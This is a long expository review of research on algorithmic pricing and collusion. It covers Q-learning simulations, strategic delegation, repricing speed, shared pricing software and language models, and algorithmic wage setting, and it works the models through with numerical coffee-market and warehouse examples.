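Den Boer and colleagues constructed a case in which a forced price cut starts a price war that looks like punishment but isn't. Two firms choose between a high and a low price. Both start high, and each charges the low price only after a round in which firm A undercut firm B. If a researcher forces A to cut its price once, both firms charge the low price in the next round and then return to the high one. The cut leaves A worse off unless it is very impatient. But A never reacts when B undercuts it, so B could charge the low price for ever and earn more. The test on A looks like successful deterrence, even though nothing deters B from cutting its price.

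With only two prices, den Boer and colleagues could also check every strategy. About 43% of their 1,000 simulations ended with both programs using a strategy that rewarded the high price, punished price cuts and was a best response to itself. More than half ended with strategies that were not in equilibrium. Even so, both programs charged the high price about three quarters of the time, so many of the high prices did not come from a collusive equilibrium. It is unclear how far this carries over to 15 prices, where the number of possible strategy pairs has 530 digits.

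Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the 15-price market. Prices ended on average 67% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. The researchers then switched learning off, repeated the forced price cut, and got the same result as Calvano and colleagues. The rival nearly always lowered its price, prices recovered in about five rounds, and the cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs.

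They then forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level, and the rival responded with a price war in 960 of the 1,024 pairs. A strategy that punishes every departure from the usual prices would also do this, but punishing a price increase is strange behaviour for a cartel. It probably happened because, in nine out of ten pairs, every possible combination of starting prices led back to the same prices or the same cycle, so the programs would have returned there after any disturbance.

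The programs also did badly against a rival that actually punished them. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired them with a fixed strategy that charges a high price until someone undercuts it, then charges the competitive price forever. Within four rounds, 77% of the programs had undercut it and permanently lost the high price. The researchers wrote two proper punishment strategies by hand that fit in a 225-row table, so the table's size was not the problem.

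A more direct test is to check whether a firm could earn more against its partner's learned policy. A firm may lose money by cutting its price once and then returning to its own learned policy, even if a longer plan would be profitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best possible plan for each program and found that it would raise discounted profit by 17.5% on average. At least one program could gain in all but one of the 1,024 pairs. They conclude that prices stay high because the programs never try the plans that would raise their profits.

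This is hard to reconcile with the 2020 paper, in which half of the sessions passed a best-response test and the average loss from not playing a best response was 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think that test considered only a single price change, after which the program returns to its learned policy. Calvano and colleagues describe it as a comparison with the best response to the rival's final strategy, which would also cover longer plans. Different training could also explain some of the gap. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five pairs of programs until they met the original stopping rule, the average gain from the best plan fell to 10.4%. Five pairs are too few to settle this, and someone should run both tests on more pairs trained in the original way.

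Two research teams have found that cutting the price for one round starts a price war and loses money, so the programs deter the simplest form of cheating. Researchers disagree about whether they deter a rival that plans ahead. The collusive equilibria Klein found with few available prices are better evidence that punishment works than his price cycles, which show mainly that prices stayed high. The short-sighted and memoryless programs studied by Asker and his co-authors and by Banchio and Mantegazza are evidence only of high prices.

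### What theory says learners can reach

Recent theorems suggest genuine collusion is at least possible for learning software. In *Algorithmic collusion and a folk theorem from learning with bounded rationality*, Cartea, Chang and colleagues (2026) prove a version of the folk theorem in which players have to learn their strategies. It covers potential games, such as the coffee market, where a single function tracks how much any player gains by changing its own action. If the players see each other's prices, remember enough rounds, are patient and rarely make mistakes, they have some chance of learning strategies that yield roughly any of the profits the folk theorem allows. These strategies are close to equilibrium even after a price cut, so the threats behind them are believable.

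Cartea and colleagues regard this as support for competition authorities' concerns. The result counters the claim that learners can reach high prices only by mistake. But the chance of reaching them, though above zero, may be tiny, and under the same theorem learners may also reach competitive prices. Unlike Q-learners, the players in the model also form expectations about their rivals and respond to them.

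In *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion*, Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2026) obtain a similar result for several kinds of learning, including Q-learning, and find a wide range of possible outcomes. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) identifies conditions under which Q-learners keep prices high by permanently punishing price cuts, and others under which they charge the high price whatever happens. So theory allows for both readings of the simulations.

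### Speed, and the choice of software

Even if Q-learners can collude, they may take too long to learn to do so for it to be useful to a firm. A typical setting in the 2020 simulations needed 850,000 rounds, which would take about 16 years at Amazon's reported pace of one price change every ten minutes. Den Boer and colleagues add that with a discount factor of 0.95, profits after the first 165 rounds contribute less than 0.1% of the discounted total. During those first rounds, the programs choose almost every price at random. They earn more than the competitive profit only because most of the 15 prices available to them are above the competitive price. If the available prices were centred on the competitive price, the programs would earn over 20% less than by competing.

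The figure of 165 rounds reflects the chosen discount factor as much as the software. If a round lasts ten minutes, a firm with a discount factor of 0.95 gives almost no weight to tomorrow's profit, and no real firm is that impatient. But a more realistic discount factor doesn't solve the problem. In den Boer and colleagues' two-price simulations, the share of collusive equilibria fell towards zero as the discount factor approached 1, because the estimates then have much further to move before exploration ends.

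Calvano and colleagues point out that profits start to rise well before learning is complete, and that firms could train their software before using it. They tested how much training carries over by giving each trained program a new partner. The collusion index dropped from 0.85 to about 0.2, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original time, though this still took tens of thousands of rounds. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso changed partners with learning switched off, prices fell from 67% to 13% of the way to the monopoly level and could not recover. Training in advance helps much less in pricing than in chess, because what the programs learn is mostly a habit shared with one partner.

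Algorithms that learn faster might collude sooner. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) cites work in which Q-learners that used a neural network instead of a table reached high prices more quickly. A neural network can apply what it learns about one price to similar prices, while a table is updated one cell at a time. Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi (2025), in *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets*, found that programs of this general kind can collude even when firms have limited stock to sell by a deadline.

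Learning speed is also less of an obstacle in financial markets, where programs can trade millions of times within days. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated traders with private information and found two routes to collusive profits. In the first, programs respond to price movements in ways that can punish a rival's aggressive trading. The second, as Hadfield and Koh explain, is a learning error in which programs stop trading aggressively after a few unlucky losses because they have learned to expect more.

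Firms would also have to choose colluding software over the alternatives. Den Boer and colleagues let Q-learning compete with Exp3, which has no memory of rivals' past prices. They measured the collusion index over the whole run, including the learning period, with a discount factor of 0.9999. Two Q-learners each scored 0.49. A firm that switched to Exp3 scored 0.62 and left its rival with 0.26. If both switched, each scored 0.37. The choice of software was therefore itself a prisoner's dilemma, since each firm did better by switching whatever its rival did, but both did worse if both switched. Surveys of the field also find little evidence that firms use Q-learning to set prices, so the exact numbers matter less than whether other software behaves the same way.

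Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) studied this choice more broadly in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*. In their experiments, each firm picked a type of trained policy and a rule for adapting it, then competed against a rival it had not trained with. When the firms had equal costs, each kind of software tested, including Q-learning and language models, had at least one equilibrium among these choices that led to collusion. So firms that choose their software to maximise profit can still end up with high prices.

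Q-learners, however, colluded less when firms interacted for fewer rounds, or when the software's initial estimates of what cooperation would earn were low. Unequal costs reduced collusion substantially. Calvano and colleagues had found only a modest effect, but their firms had no choice of software. Luo and colleagues also found no believable threats in any pair of trained policies, even where prices were high.

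## The view that delegation raises prices even without collusion

Several economists argue that delegation itself can raise prices, because the instructions an owner gives to a manager or a program can lead rivals to charge more. High prices without believable threats, such as those Luo and colleagues found, therefore need not come from a failure to learn. The argument is older than pricing software, and whether it holds depends on details such as whether rivals can see the instructions.

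### Managers with a goal other than profit

In 1960, Thomas Schelling pointed out that people can gain by committing themselves to act against their apparent interests, because others then adjust their own behavior. John Vickers, Steven Sklivas, and Fershtman and Judd (*Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, 1987) applied this idea to firms. In their models of "strategic delegation", owners first decide what to reward their managers for, and the managers then compete.

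Suppose one owner in the coffee market tells her manager to treat each unit as costing k, although it costs 3. For any rival price r, his best price becomes 3 + k/2 + r/4. If k is 3.4, he charges 0.2 more than before at any given rival price. The rival's manager still follows the old rule, so he raises his price by a quarter of the first firm's increase. The first firm's price is now slightly too high given what the rival charges, but it loses very little profit from this because its price is still close to the best one, and it gains more from the rival's increase.

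| | Prices | Profits |
|---|---|---|
| Both managers use the true cost of 3 | 6 and 6 | 18 and 18 |
| One manager uses 3.40 | 6.21 and 6.05 | 18.08 and 18.65 |
| Both managers use 3.41 | 6.27 and 6.27 | 18.74 and 18.74 |

An owner who does this alone gains only 0.08, while her rival gains 0.65 without doing anything. The rival can earn a little more by giving a similar instruction. When both owners choose their best instruction, profits rise a third of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, without either manager making threats.

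An owner can get the same result through pay. Fershtman and Judd studied contracts that base a manager's pay on both profit and revenue. To make a coffee manager act as if the cost were 3.41, the owner would pay him in proportion to 1.14 times profit minus 0.14 times revenue, so higher revenue would lower his pay for any given profit. Few sales managers have a contract like that, and the more familiar sales bonus pushes prices down.

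The effect reverses when firms choose quantities. Suppose two firms decide how much of an identical good to make, the market price is 12 minus their total output, and each unit costs 3. If both managers pursue profit, each firm makes 3 units, the price is 6, and each earns 9. A manager who expects his rival to produce more will produce less, so each owner wants an aggressive manager. An owner who hires one alone can raise her profit to about 10.1 and cut her rival's to about 5.1. If both owners do it, each tells her manager to treat the unit cost as 1.2, and each firm makes 3.6 units. Customers benefit because the price falls to 4.8, but each firm's profit drops to 6.48.

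The prediction therefore depends on what the firms commit to. Online shops can change prices within minutes, so the price version suits them better. An airline that fixes its number of flights months ahead is closer to the quantity version, even if software then prices every seat. Timing also matters. In *Strategic delegation in a sequential model with multiple stages* (2011), managers commit to quantities one after another, and delegation helps the firms that move late and hurts those that move early.

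Miller and Pazgal (2001), in *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation*, showed that if owners can also tie a manager's pay to the rival's profit, the outcome is the same whether managers set prices or quantities. In the coffee market, the price is then 6.375 in both cases, up from 6 when managers set prices and down from 6.6 when they set quantities. To reach 6.375 when setting prices, each manager must count a third of the rival's profit as his own. A competition authority would presumably question such a contract if it found one.

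### Whether rivals can see the instruction

These results require each manager to know what the other has been told. Suppose both coffee owners announce a cost of 3.41, but one secretly tells her manager to use the true cost. Her rival still charges 6.27, but she charges 6.07 and earns 18.83 instead of 18.74. The other owner has the same incentive, so neither announcement is believable. If the instructions stay secret, the price goes back to 6.

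Publishing executive pay doesn't fully solve this. *Strategic delegation in a sequential model with multiple stages* mentions the economist Michael Katz's objection that such announcements show what managers received, but not the rule that determined it.

An owner who uses a language model can put the instruction in the prompt. Prompts clearly affect prices. Fish and colleagues found that small changes in wording affected them substantially, and in the simulations reported in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), language models responded to a plain instruction to avoid collusion. But rivals cannot read the prompt and can only infer it from the prices they see, and the owner can rewrite it in seconds. If she sticks to it only because rivals would notice a lower price and respond, then tacit collusion is keeping prices high.

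The speed of a purchased pricing tool is a more believable commitment than a sentence in a prompt, because rivals can observe it more easily. In a letter to the British competition authority, MacKay and Brown reported that in March 2021 Repricer.com offered online merchants software that reacted to rivals' prices within 90 seconds for $249 a month, or hourly repricing for $79 a month. A rival can find out which one a merchant uses by changing its own price and timing the response. It cannot see the merchant's other settings, such as the lowest price the software may charge.

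### When one firm reprices faster

In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2019), pricing speed plays the same role as the manager's contract. Suppose one coffee firm sets its price once a week, and the other reprices as soon as it sees that price. The fast firm charges its best response, which is 4.5 plus a quarter of the slow firm's price. The slow firm knows that if it raises its price by 1, the fast firm will raise its own by 0.25, so it expects to lose only 1.75 units of sales instead of 2. It therefore charges about 6.21, and the fast firm charges about 6.05.

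These prices and the resulting profits are the same as those in the table when only one owner gives her manager a false cost. The fast firm earns 18.65 and the slow one 18.08. Customers of both firms pay more than they would if neither firm could react, even though the fast firm looks like the tougher competitor because it undercuts its rival. The effect shrinks if the fast firm takes longer to respond. If half of the week's customers buy before it can respond, the slow firm charges only 6.10.

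When both firms reprice equally often and neither commits to a rule, the price returns to 6. But Brown and MacKay point out that the slower firm would rather not buy faster software, because catching up would cut its profit from 18.08 to 18. Their model predicts that firms will choose different speeds, so the price can stay above 6.

In the coffee market, though, the advantage of staying slow is worth only 0.08 per round, and speed has other benefits. Suppose the cost alternates between 1.5 and 4.5, as in the earlier example of prices that follow costs. Against a fast rival, a firm would earn about 17 on average if it could not adjust its price and 18.5 if it adjusted as quickly as the rival. Brown and MacKay accept that the need to follow changing demand may lead firms to choose equal speeds.

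In 2018 and 2019, the five biggest online sellers of allergy medicines differed widely in how quickly they could change prices. Two could do so within the hour, one changed prices daily, and two changed them weekly, early on Sunday mornings. When one of the weekly retailers changed the price of a product, the two fastest made 13% and 34% more price changes than usual on the same product over the next three days. For identical products, the daily retailer charged about 10% more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers about 30% more.

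This is the order the model predicts, but the gaps look too large for speed alone to explain. In the coffee market the slow firm charges less than 3% more, and even in Brown and MacKay's two-firm example, where production costs nothing, the difference is at most 20%. Shipping and distribution costs did not explain much of the gap between retailers, but some retailers may have had more loyal customers. Brown and MacKay allowed for such differences when they fitted their model to the data, and calculated that unequal speeds raised average prices by 5% and profits by 10%. These estimates assume that firms compete in the way the model describes.

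### Choosing a rule that follows the rival

Firms with equally fast software can also charge more than 6 if each commits to a rule that depends on the other's price. Suppose both coffee firms tell their software to charge

1.75 + 0.75 × (rival's price).

The two rules are consistent only when both firms charge 7, and each firm then earns 20. A firm considering a fixed lower price knows that its rival's software would match three quarters of the cut. Given that response, 7 is the firm's most profitable price.

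Brown and MacKay proved that simple rules of this kind can support almost any price, including prices below 6. But low prices need strange rules, such as each firm cutting its price by 1.5 whenever the other raises its own by 1, which is what it would take to hold the coffee price at 5. The price stays at the competitive level of 6 only if neither rule reacts to small changes in the rival's price. Even if one firm uses the ordinary best-response rule, the other has a reason to charge 6.21.

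It is debatable whether this still counts as pricing without collusion. The rules don't use past prices, and an outsider who knew little about demand could mistake them for normal competition. But a firm keeps its price at 7 because it expects its rival to respond quickly to a cut, which is very close to the reasoning behind tacit collusion. The unequal-speed result is a clearer case of pricing without collusion, because the fast firm always does what is best for it at that moment.

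A badly chosen pair of pricing rules can also raise prices to absurd levels. Brown and MacKay describe two Amazon merchants selling the same book about flies. One charged 0.9983 times the other's price, and the other charged 1.270589 times the first's. Each round of updates raised both prices by about 27%, and the book's price eventually reached nearly $24 million.

Lamba and Zhuk (2022), in *Pricing with algorithms*, asked which pricing algorithms firms would choose if they could revise them from time to time. Each firm's algorithm sets a price for every price the rival might charge, and reacts almost immediately. Before choosing a new algorithm, a firm can therefore try each price and see how the rival's algorithm responds, in so little time that the test costs almost nothing.

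Suppose the coffee firms can charge only 6 or 7.5, and firm A's algorithm always charges 6. When firm B next revises its algorithm, it does better to match A's price than to always charge 6. B's profit is the same at first, since both firms still charge 6. But when A next revises its algorithm, it discovers that B will match a price of 7.5, so A chooses a matching algorithm too and starts at 7.5. Both firms then earn 20.25 instead of 18.

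Lamba and Zhuk proved that the monopoly price is the only lasting outcome in two-price markets like this one. With more prices, both firms earn at least the competitive profit, and at least one eventually earns roughly the monopoly profit or more. This result is much stronger than the folk theorem, which also allows firms to charge 6 forever. Their model builds on earlier work by Bruno Salcedo. Matthew Leisten has also studied firms that commit to pricing algorithms.

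The strong conclusion depends on a restriction. Lamba and Zhuk mostly consider equilibria in which a firm chooses its algorithm based only on the one its rival is using now. When they let firms also consider the past, many more outcomes become possible, including lasting conflict. They defend the restriction by arguing that the other equilibria require firms to hold very specific beliefs about each other.

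The result also requires firms to leave their algorithms unchanged between revisions. If B could replace its matching algorithm as soon as A raised its price, B would charge 6 and earn 22.5 for a while, so A would have no reason to trust B. The human participants in the experiment by Normann and colleagues similarly undercut or overrode software that would have kept prices high.

Commitment can even make ordinary collusion harder. Brown and MacKay note that if firms earn more when they compete, a return to competition is a milder punishment. If the coffee firms earned 18.74 instead of 18 after collusion broke down, they would need a discount factor of at least 0.63, rather than 0.53, to keep the price at 7.5.

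### High prices when one seller ignores the other

A rule that follows a rival's price resembles a threat. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) studied a model that doesn't require such a rule. Two sellers offer an identical good. One, the learner, uses a no-regret method. The other, the optimizer, knows this and looks for the pricing policy that earns it the most, which may ignore the learner's prices completely.

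Suppose the good costs nothing to make and each round has one buyer, who will pay up to 8. The optimizer picks its price at random each round, charging 8 slightly more than half the time and 4 otherwise. If the learner charges just under 4, it wins every sale and earns almost 4 per round. If it charges just under 8, it wins only when the optimizer charges 8, but earns slightly more than 4 per round on average. So it learns to charge just under 8. The optimizer then sells only when it charges 4, and earns about 2 per round on average. Buyers pay about 6 on average, although competition would have driven the price close to zero.

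The optimizer can earn more by spreading its prices between about 2.9 and 8. Each seller then earns about 2.9 per round, and the average price is 2/e, or about 74%, of the most the buyer would pay. Numerical work by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also points to 74%. Their theorems guarantee a smaller fraction whenever the optimizer earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random.

Neither seller here is failing to optimise, though Calvano and colleagues regard high prices without punishment as such a failure. If the learner has no swap regret, the optimizer can use a fixed mix of prices that gives neither seller a reason to change its software. The optimizer could undercut the learner today, but the learner would adapt, and the optimizer would lose the high price. In Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025), the economist Mallesh Pai points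 out that it is hard for a regulator to object to prices when there is no threat or agreement.

The earlier results on learning imply that high prices disappear if both sellers have no swap regret or both use mean-based no-regret methods. The high-price result also relies on there being only two sellers, because Maiti and colleagues showed that among three or more, two with no swap regret are enough to bring prices down. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also assume that buyers purchase the same total amount at any price up to the maximum, which makes high prices unusually attractive. In the coffee market, where customers buy less as prices rise, the gain from high prices would probably be smaller.

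Firms can also profit by using pricing software that learns slowly, even if it is certain to reach the competitive price eventually. In *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026), two firms each use software to choose between a high and a low price. The software starts with some probability of charging the high price and gradually lowers that probability, faster when the low price offers a bigger advantage. The firms choose only how quickly their software adjusts.

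In their example, each firm earns 8 if both charge the high price and loses 1 if both charge the low one. A firm that undercuts its rival earns 9, and the rival loses 3. Switching to the low price therefore gains a firm 1 if its rival charges the high price and 2 if its rival charges the low one. If one firm's software drops its price sooner, the other's has more reason to follow, so both firms slow their software down to prolong the period of high prices. When both start with a 90% chance of charging the high price, there is an equilibrium in which each picks a finite speed, and more patient firms pick slower speeds.

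If undercutting a high-price rival raises a firm's profit more than matching a low-price one, faster software is always better and the firms race each other to get it. Otherwise, slower software can be better, but only if a firm loses a lot when its rival drops to the low price. In the example, this loss is 10, five times the gain from matching a low-price rival. In the coffee market with prices of 6 and 7.5, the loss and the gain are both 4.5. That loss is too small to satisfy the theorem, so the coffee firms would probably still want faster software. The advantage of slower software is also temporary and depends on prices being high when the software starts.

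### When rivals buy the same pricing software

The discussion so far has assumed that each firm chooses its own software. But landlords, hotels and petrol stations often buy theirs from a specialist that also serves their competitors, which has led to lawsuits in the United States. Harrington and Ortner (2025), in *The Equilibrium Design of a Third-Party's Pricing Algorithm*, argue that a developer working for its own profit would not build in a high price. The worry is that it would, so that its customers earn enough to pay it a large fee.

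In their model, many small firms sell in several local markets, and only the developer can tell where demand is strong. Suppose each firm faces the coffee demand curve, but with the constant 12 replaced by 9 in weak markets and 15 in strong ones, which are equally common. Without software, each firm charges 6 everywhere and earns 18 on average. If the firms could observe demand and designed their own software, they would charge 5 in weak markets and 7 in strong ones. A developer that serves all the firms recommends 4.5 and 7.5, provided the firms care enough about future profits. The average price is 6 in all three cases.

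The developer keeps the average price at 6 because a built-in markup would help firms that refuse to buy the software more than it would help customers, which would lower the fee it could charge. At prices of 4.5 and 7.5, a customer earns 20.25 before the fee and a firm without the software earns 18, so the developer can charge 2.25. If it raised both prices by 0.75, its customers would earn about 21.9. But a firm that refused to buy could undercut them at 6.19 and earn about 20.3, so the developer could charge only 1.6.

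Buyers can lose even though the average price stays the same, because prices are higher in the markets where they want to buy more. In this example, their average surplus for every two firms falls from 40 with independently designed software to 38.25 with the developer's software. The developer's fee equals the firms' entire gain from the software, so they end up with 18 again.

The developer also needs firms to follow its recommendations. In a strong market, a firm would like to charge less than the 7.5 everyone else charges. Harrington and Ortner assume that the developer cuts off any firm that disobeys. If firms care only about the current round, this threat doesn't deter them, and the developer can only recommend the prices they would have chosen themselves.

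The conclusion about average prices depends on the assumption about the developer's aim. Harrington and Ortner cite models in which the developer instead pursues its customers' joint profit as part of a collusive arrangement. In those models the developer does add a markup, which grows with the variability of demand. Their own model also assumes that each firm is too small for its decision to affect the design. The paper discloses that Harrington had advised a defendant in private litigation over such software, and states that nobody involved in the case funded or reviewed the paper.

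Sharing information might lower prices. Managerial Econ's *Algorithmic Pricing Paper by some middling economist* (2026) summarises Luke Froeb, Steven Tschantz and Daniel Sokol's model of firms with limited capacity, such as landlords. When these firms share occupancy data, they compete harder, because each can respond to the actual number of vacancies instead of the average. Firms also gain less from collusion when occupancy is high, since a nearly full building has little room for a rival's customers.

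### When rivals use the same language model

Sellers who ask the same language model what to charge share a supplier, even if they don't buy any pricing software. Cao and Hu (2026), in *LLM Collusion*, describe such a model with two numbers. Its propensity is its internal bias towards recommending high prices, which changes as the model is retrained. Its output fidelity is how closely its recommendations follow that bias. A company that wants reproducible answers will set the fidelity high.

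A simplified example, which is not Cao and Hu's own model, shows why this matters. Suppose a shared model recommends a price of either 6 or 7.5 to each of two coffee firms, and retraining favours whichever recommendation has earned more. If both firms always get the same answer, 7.5 earns 20.25 and 6 earns 18, so the model shifts towards 7.5. If the answers are independent, 6 earns more. Suppose instead that the firms get the same answer 60% of the time and independent answers otherwise. Then 7.5 earns more only if the model already recommends it more than half the time, so final prices depend on how often the model recommends 7.5 at the start. If that 60% share is lowered to less than half, 6 always earns more.

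Cao and Hu find a similar threshold for fidelity. Below it, prices always become competitive in the long run. Above it, both competitive and collusive pricing are stable, and the model's initial bias determines which one emerges. With perfect fidelity, the sellers end up fully colluding unless the model starts out certain to recommend low prices. In the collusive case, the model still occasionally recommends a low price, which could make the collusive pattern harder to prove.

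Once the model leans towards high prices, retraining it less often makes them last longer, because each retraining uses a larger batch of results and a run of bad luck is less likely to push the model back towards competition. The range of starting points that could lead to either outcome shrinks with the square root of the batch size, so quadrupling the batch size halves the range.

The argument holds only if the sellers' profits influence the model they share. This is plausible for a specialised pricing model that its developer retrains on customers' results. It is much less plausible for a general-purpose language model, because the results of two coffee sellers would make up a negligible part of its training data.

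Using different models should weaken the effect because the recommendations would coincide less often. Mixing methods had this effect for the UCB programs that Bichler and colleagues studied. But a smaller version of the same language model may not be different enough. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* found that simulated sellers using models of different sizes still kept prices high, with the larger model setting the price and the smaller one following.

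Sellers must also follow the advice rather than exploit it. A coffee firm that receives a recommended price of 7.5, and knows that its rival probably received the same one, can gain by undercutting it. Undercutting becomes safer the more reliably the shared model gives both firms the same answer.

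## The view that algorithmic management gives employers more power over workers

Firms that compete for customers often compete for workers too, and software could weaken both kinds of competition. Critics worry that employers will use it to find the lowest pay each worker would accept, or to coordinate pay with each other. They also worry that if many employers rely on the same hiring model, applicants it rejects will have nowhere left to apply.

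### How far an employer can underpay

Suppose each worker in a warehouse adds 30 an hour to its revenue, and the warehouse pays everyone the same wage, w. Its monopsony power depends on the elasticity of labour supply, e, which is the percentage by which its workforce grows if it raises pay by 1%. The raise costs the warehouse 1% of w for each worker it already has. It also brings in e% more workers, and the warehouse earns 30 − w on each of them. The most profitable wage is the one at which the cost equals the gain:

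w = e × (30 − w), which gives w = 30 × e/(1 + e).

The warehouse therefore pays 24 if e is 4 and 20 if e is 2, matching the four fifths and two thirds given earlier. Its profit per worker is 6 at the higher wage and 10 at the lower one.

*Monopsony Makes it Big* (Caldwell, Dube and Naidu, 2026) reports that most estimates of e fall between 1 and 4, with a median of about 2. An employer can have this power even when it has competitors, because workers may prefer the job they have. Even on online labour platforms, where changing employers should be easy, some estimates are as low as 0.1, according to *Implications of algorithmic wage setting on online labor platforms* (Dawid, Harting and Neugart, 2023). At that elasticity, the formula gives a wage of 9% of output.

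Most employers probably don't use all the power they have under the formula. Kline (2025) notes in *Labor Market Monopsony* that estimates of monopsony power often imply implausibly large profits. Caldwell and her co-authors describe firms that pay round-number wages, pay the same wage across a whole country, or worry that staff will find their pay unfair.

Such habits cost an employer little. Suppose 900 people could work at the warehouse, and w² of them would accept a wage of w, which makes e equal to 2. At a wage of 20, the warehouse employs 400 people and earns 4,000 an hour. If it pays 22 out of habit, it earns 3,872, or 3% less. Workers' surplus, the difference between their pay and the least they would have accepted, is about 2,670 an hour at a wage of 20 and 3,550 at 22. If software cut the wage from 22 to 20, the owner would gain 128 an hour and workers would lose about 880.

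A change of managers may already have had this effect at some companies. Caldwell and colleagues discuss a study in which firms paid workers less after they switched to managers with MBAs, and profits rose although productivity did not. They suggest that the new managers used power the firms already had. Firms could do the same with pay software, which can measure e cheaply by offering different wages to random groups of workers. *Algorithmic Personalized Wages* (Teachout, 2023) lists such experiments among five ways algorithms make pay differ.

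Monitoring software can lower pay in another way. In a model that Caldwell and colleagues describe, workers who slack off lose their jobs if the employer notices. Suppose a worker values avoiding the effort at 2 an hour and could earn 12 elsewhere. If the employer catches slackers 20% of the time, it must pay at least 12 + 2/0.2 = 22 to make effort worthwhile. If software raises that chance to 80%, 14.5 is enough. The employer may then hire more people, because each one costs less, but its existing workers could lose up to 7.5 an hour.

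### Pay set worker by worker

The warehouse pays 20 to people who would have accepted 10 because it cannot tell who they are. Software might estimate the least each person would accept from the jobs he has taken or refused. Kala (2026) interprets the changes in drivers' pay after Uber adopted algorithmic pay in 2022 as the result of such estimates. If the estimates were perfect, the warehouse would pay each person that minimum and hire all 900 people, since nobody would cost more than he adds.

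| | One wage for everyone | Each worker's lowest acceptable pay | Fully competitive wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers hired | 400 | 900 | 900 |
| Average wage | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| Employer's profit | 4,000 | 9,000 | 0 |
| Workers' surplus | 2,670 | 0 | 9,000 |

Average pay is still 20, so a study of average pay alone would show no change. But the 400 people who would have worked anyway now earn 13.3 on average, a third less than before. The average is unchanged only because the 500 new workers earn about 25.

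The legal scholar Veena Dubal (2023) calls personalised pay of this kind algorithmic wage discrimination. *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* defines the term more broadly than economists would. In her account, firms calculate pay from detailed data on location, behaviour and demand, using formulas that keep changing and that workers cannot see. Firms do this to steer workers' behaviour, and may pay as little as the system determines workers will accept.

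Dubal objects to personalised pay partly because it is unfair. LPE Project's *The House Always Wins* says that people "doing the same work, with the same skill, for the same company" may earn different hourly pay. She also objects that workers can hardly predict what they will earn, and compares logging in for a shift to gambling. Both objections would stand even if average pay went up. Equitable Growth's *Algorithmic wage discrimination requires policy solutions that enforce predictability* argues that classifying gig workers as employees would not be enough to end the practice, because Uber and Lyft could still personalise pay above a low legal minimum. Teachout expects personalised pay to spread from gig work to ordinary jobs.

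Economists reply that personalised pay can raise employment. Kline explains that an employer that pays everyone the same wage hires too few people because it lacks information. The warehouse would profit from paying 25 to someone who adds 30, but it doesn't know who won't work for less than 25, and paying everyone 25 costs too much. With individual pay, it hires 900 people instead of 400. In the table, though, the 500 extra workers gain nothing, because each is paid only just enough to take the job. The owner keeps the whole benefit unless competition passes some of it on to customers.

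The extra hiring may not raise total output. Suppose a worker produces output worth 36 an hour at a rival firm that pays him 24. The warehouse can hire him away by offering 25, although his output there would be worth only 30. If the rival can also make individual offers, it will outbid the warehouse, which will go no higher than 30, and he will stay where he is with a raise of 6. Personalised pay is therefore most dangerous for workers who have no second employer bidding for them.

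Less accurate software can help workers. If the warehouse can tell only whether someone would accept 20, it keeps paying 20 to those who would and offers the others about 25.3. It then hires 239 more people, and nobody loses. But if it can tell only whether someone would accept 10, it cuts the pay of 100 people from 20 to 10 and raises everyone else's to about 21.5.

Workers can also mislead the software by refusing offers they would be happy to take. A driver who accepts 12 for a trip may get 12 from then on, while one who holds out may get 15. Someone who needs the money today cannot afford to hold out, so the software may pay the neediest workers the least.

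In ordinary jobs, law and custom limit how far pay can vary. Kline mentions the US Equal Pay Act of 1963, which requires equal pay for men and women who do equal work, and the damage to morale when colleagues in similar roles earn different wages. An app that shows each driver only his own offer weakens the restraint that comes from morale. Online tools that predict salaries from crowd-sourced data might strengthen it by showing workers what others earn. *Who Benefits from Salary Prediction Tools*, by Kamp, Creel and Fazelpour, studies these tools by simulation.

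### Employers that follow each other's pay

Employers can also hold pay down together. Suppose there are two warehouses, workers still add 30 an hour, and each warehouse can hire

2 × (own wage) − (rival's wage)

workers. A warehouse that raises its wage by 1 gains two workers, one of them from its rival. The competitive wage is 20, at which each warehouse has 20 workers, earns 200 an hour and faces an elasticity of 2. If the two always change pay together, neither can take workers from the other, so the elasticity falls to 1 and the most profitable wage falls to 15. Each warehouse then has 15 workers and earns 225.

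A shared pay tool that maximised the warehouses' joint profit would recommend pay of 15. Tacit collusion could also keep pay there if each warehouse expected a raise to start a bidding war. This would require a discount factor of about 0.53, the same as for the monopoly price in the coffee market.

Pay can fall without any such threat if each employer's software follows market wages. Suppose each warehouse commits to matching three quarters of any change in its rival's wage. A raise of 1 then attracts only 1.25 extra workers instead of 2, and the wage can settle at about 16.7. This would look to an outsider like ordinary benchmarking against local pay.

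Dawid and colleagues simulated two employers on an online labour platform to see what wages self-learning software would set. Each employer used a deep Q-network, which is Q-learning with a neural network instead of a table. The competitive wage was 19.6, and the wage that maximised joint profit was 5.2. The standard version used experience replay, meaning the software learned from a sample of past rounds as well as the latest one. Wages ended near 19.6 in the vast majority of 100 runs. Without replay, they ended near 5.2 in most runs. With four or five employers, wages ended near the competitive level with or without replay.

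Hiding each employer's wage from the other made little difference, although it should make collusion harder. In that version, the software based its choice only on its own previous wage, so it could not directly punish a rival for raising wages. The low wages there look more like a failure to learn than tacit collusion. Employers using the standard software, which includes replay, would mostly have avoided that failure.

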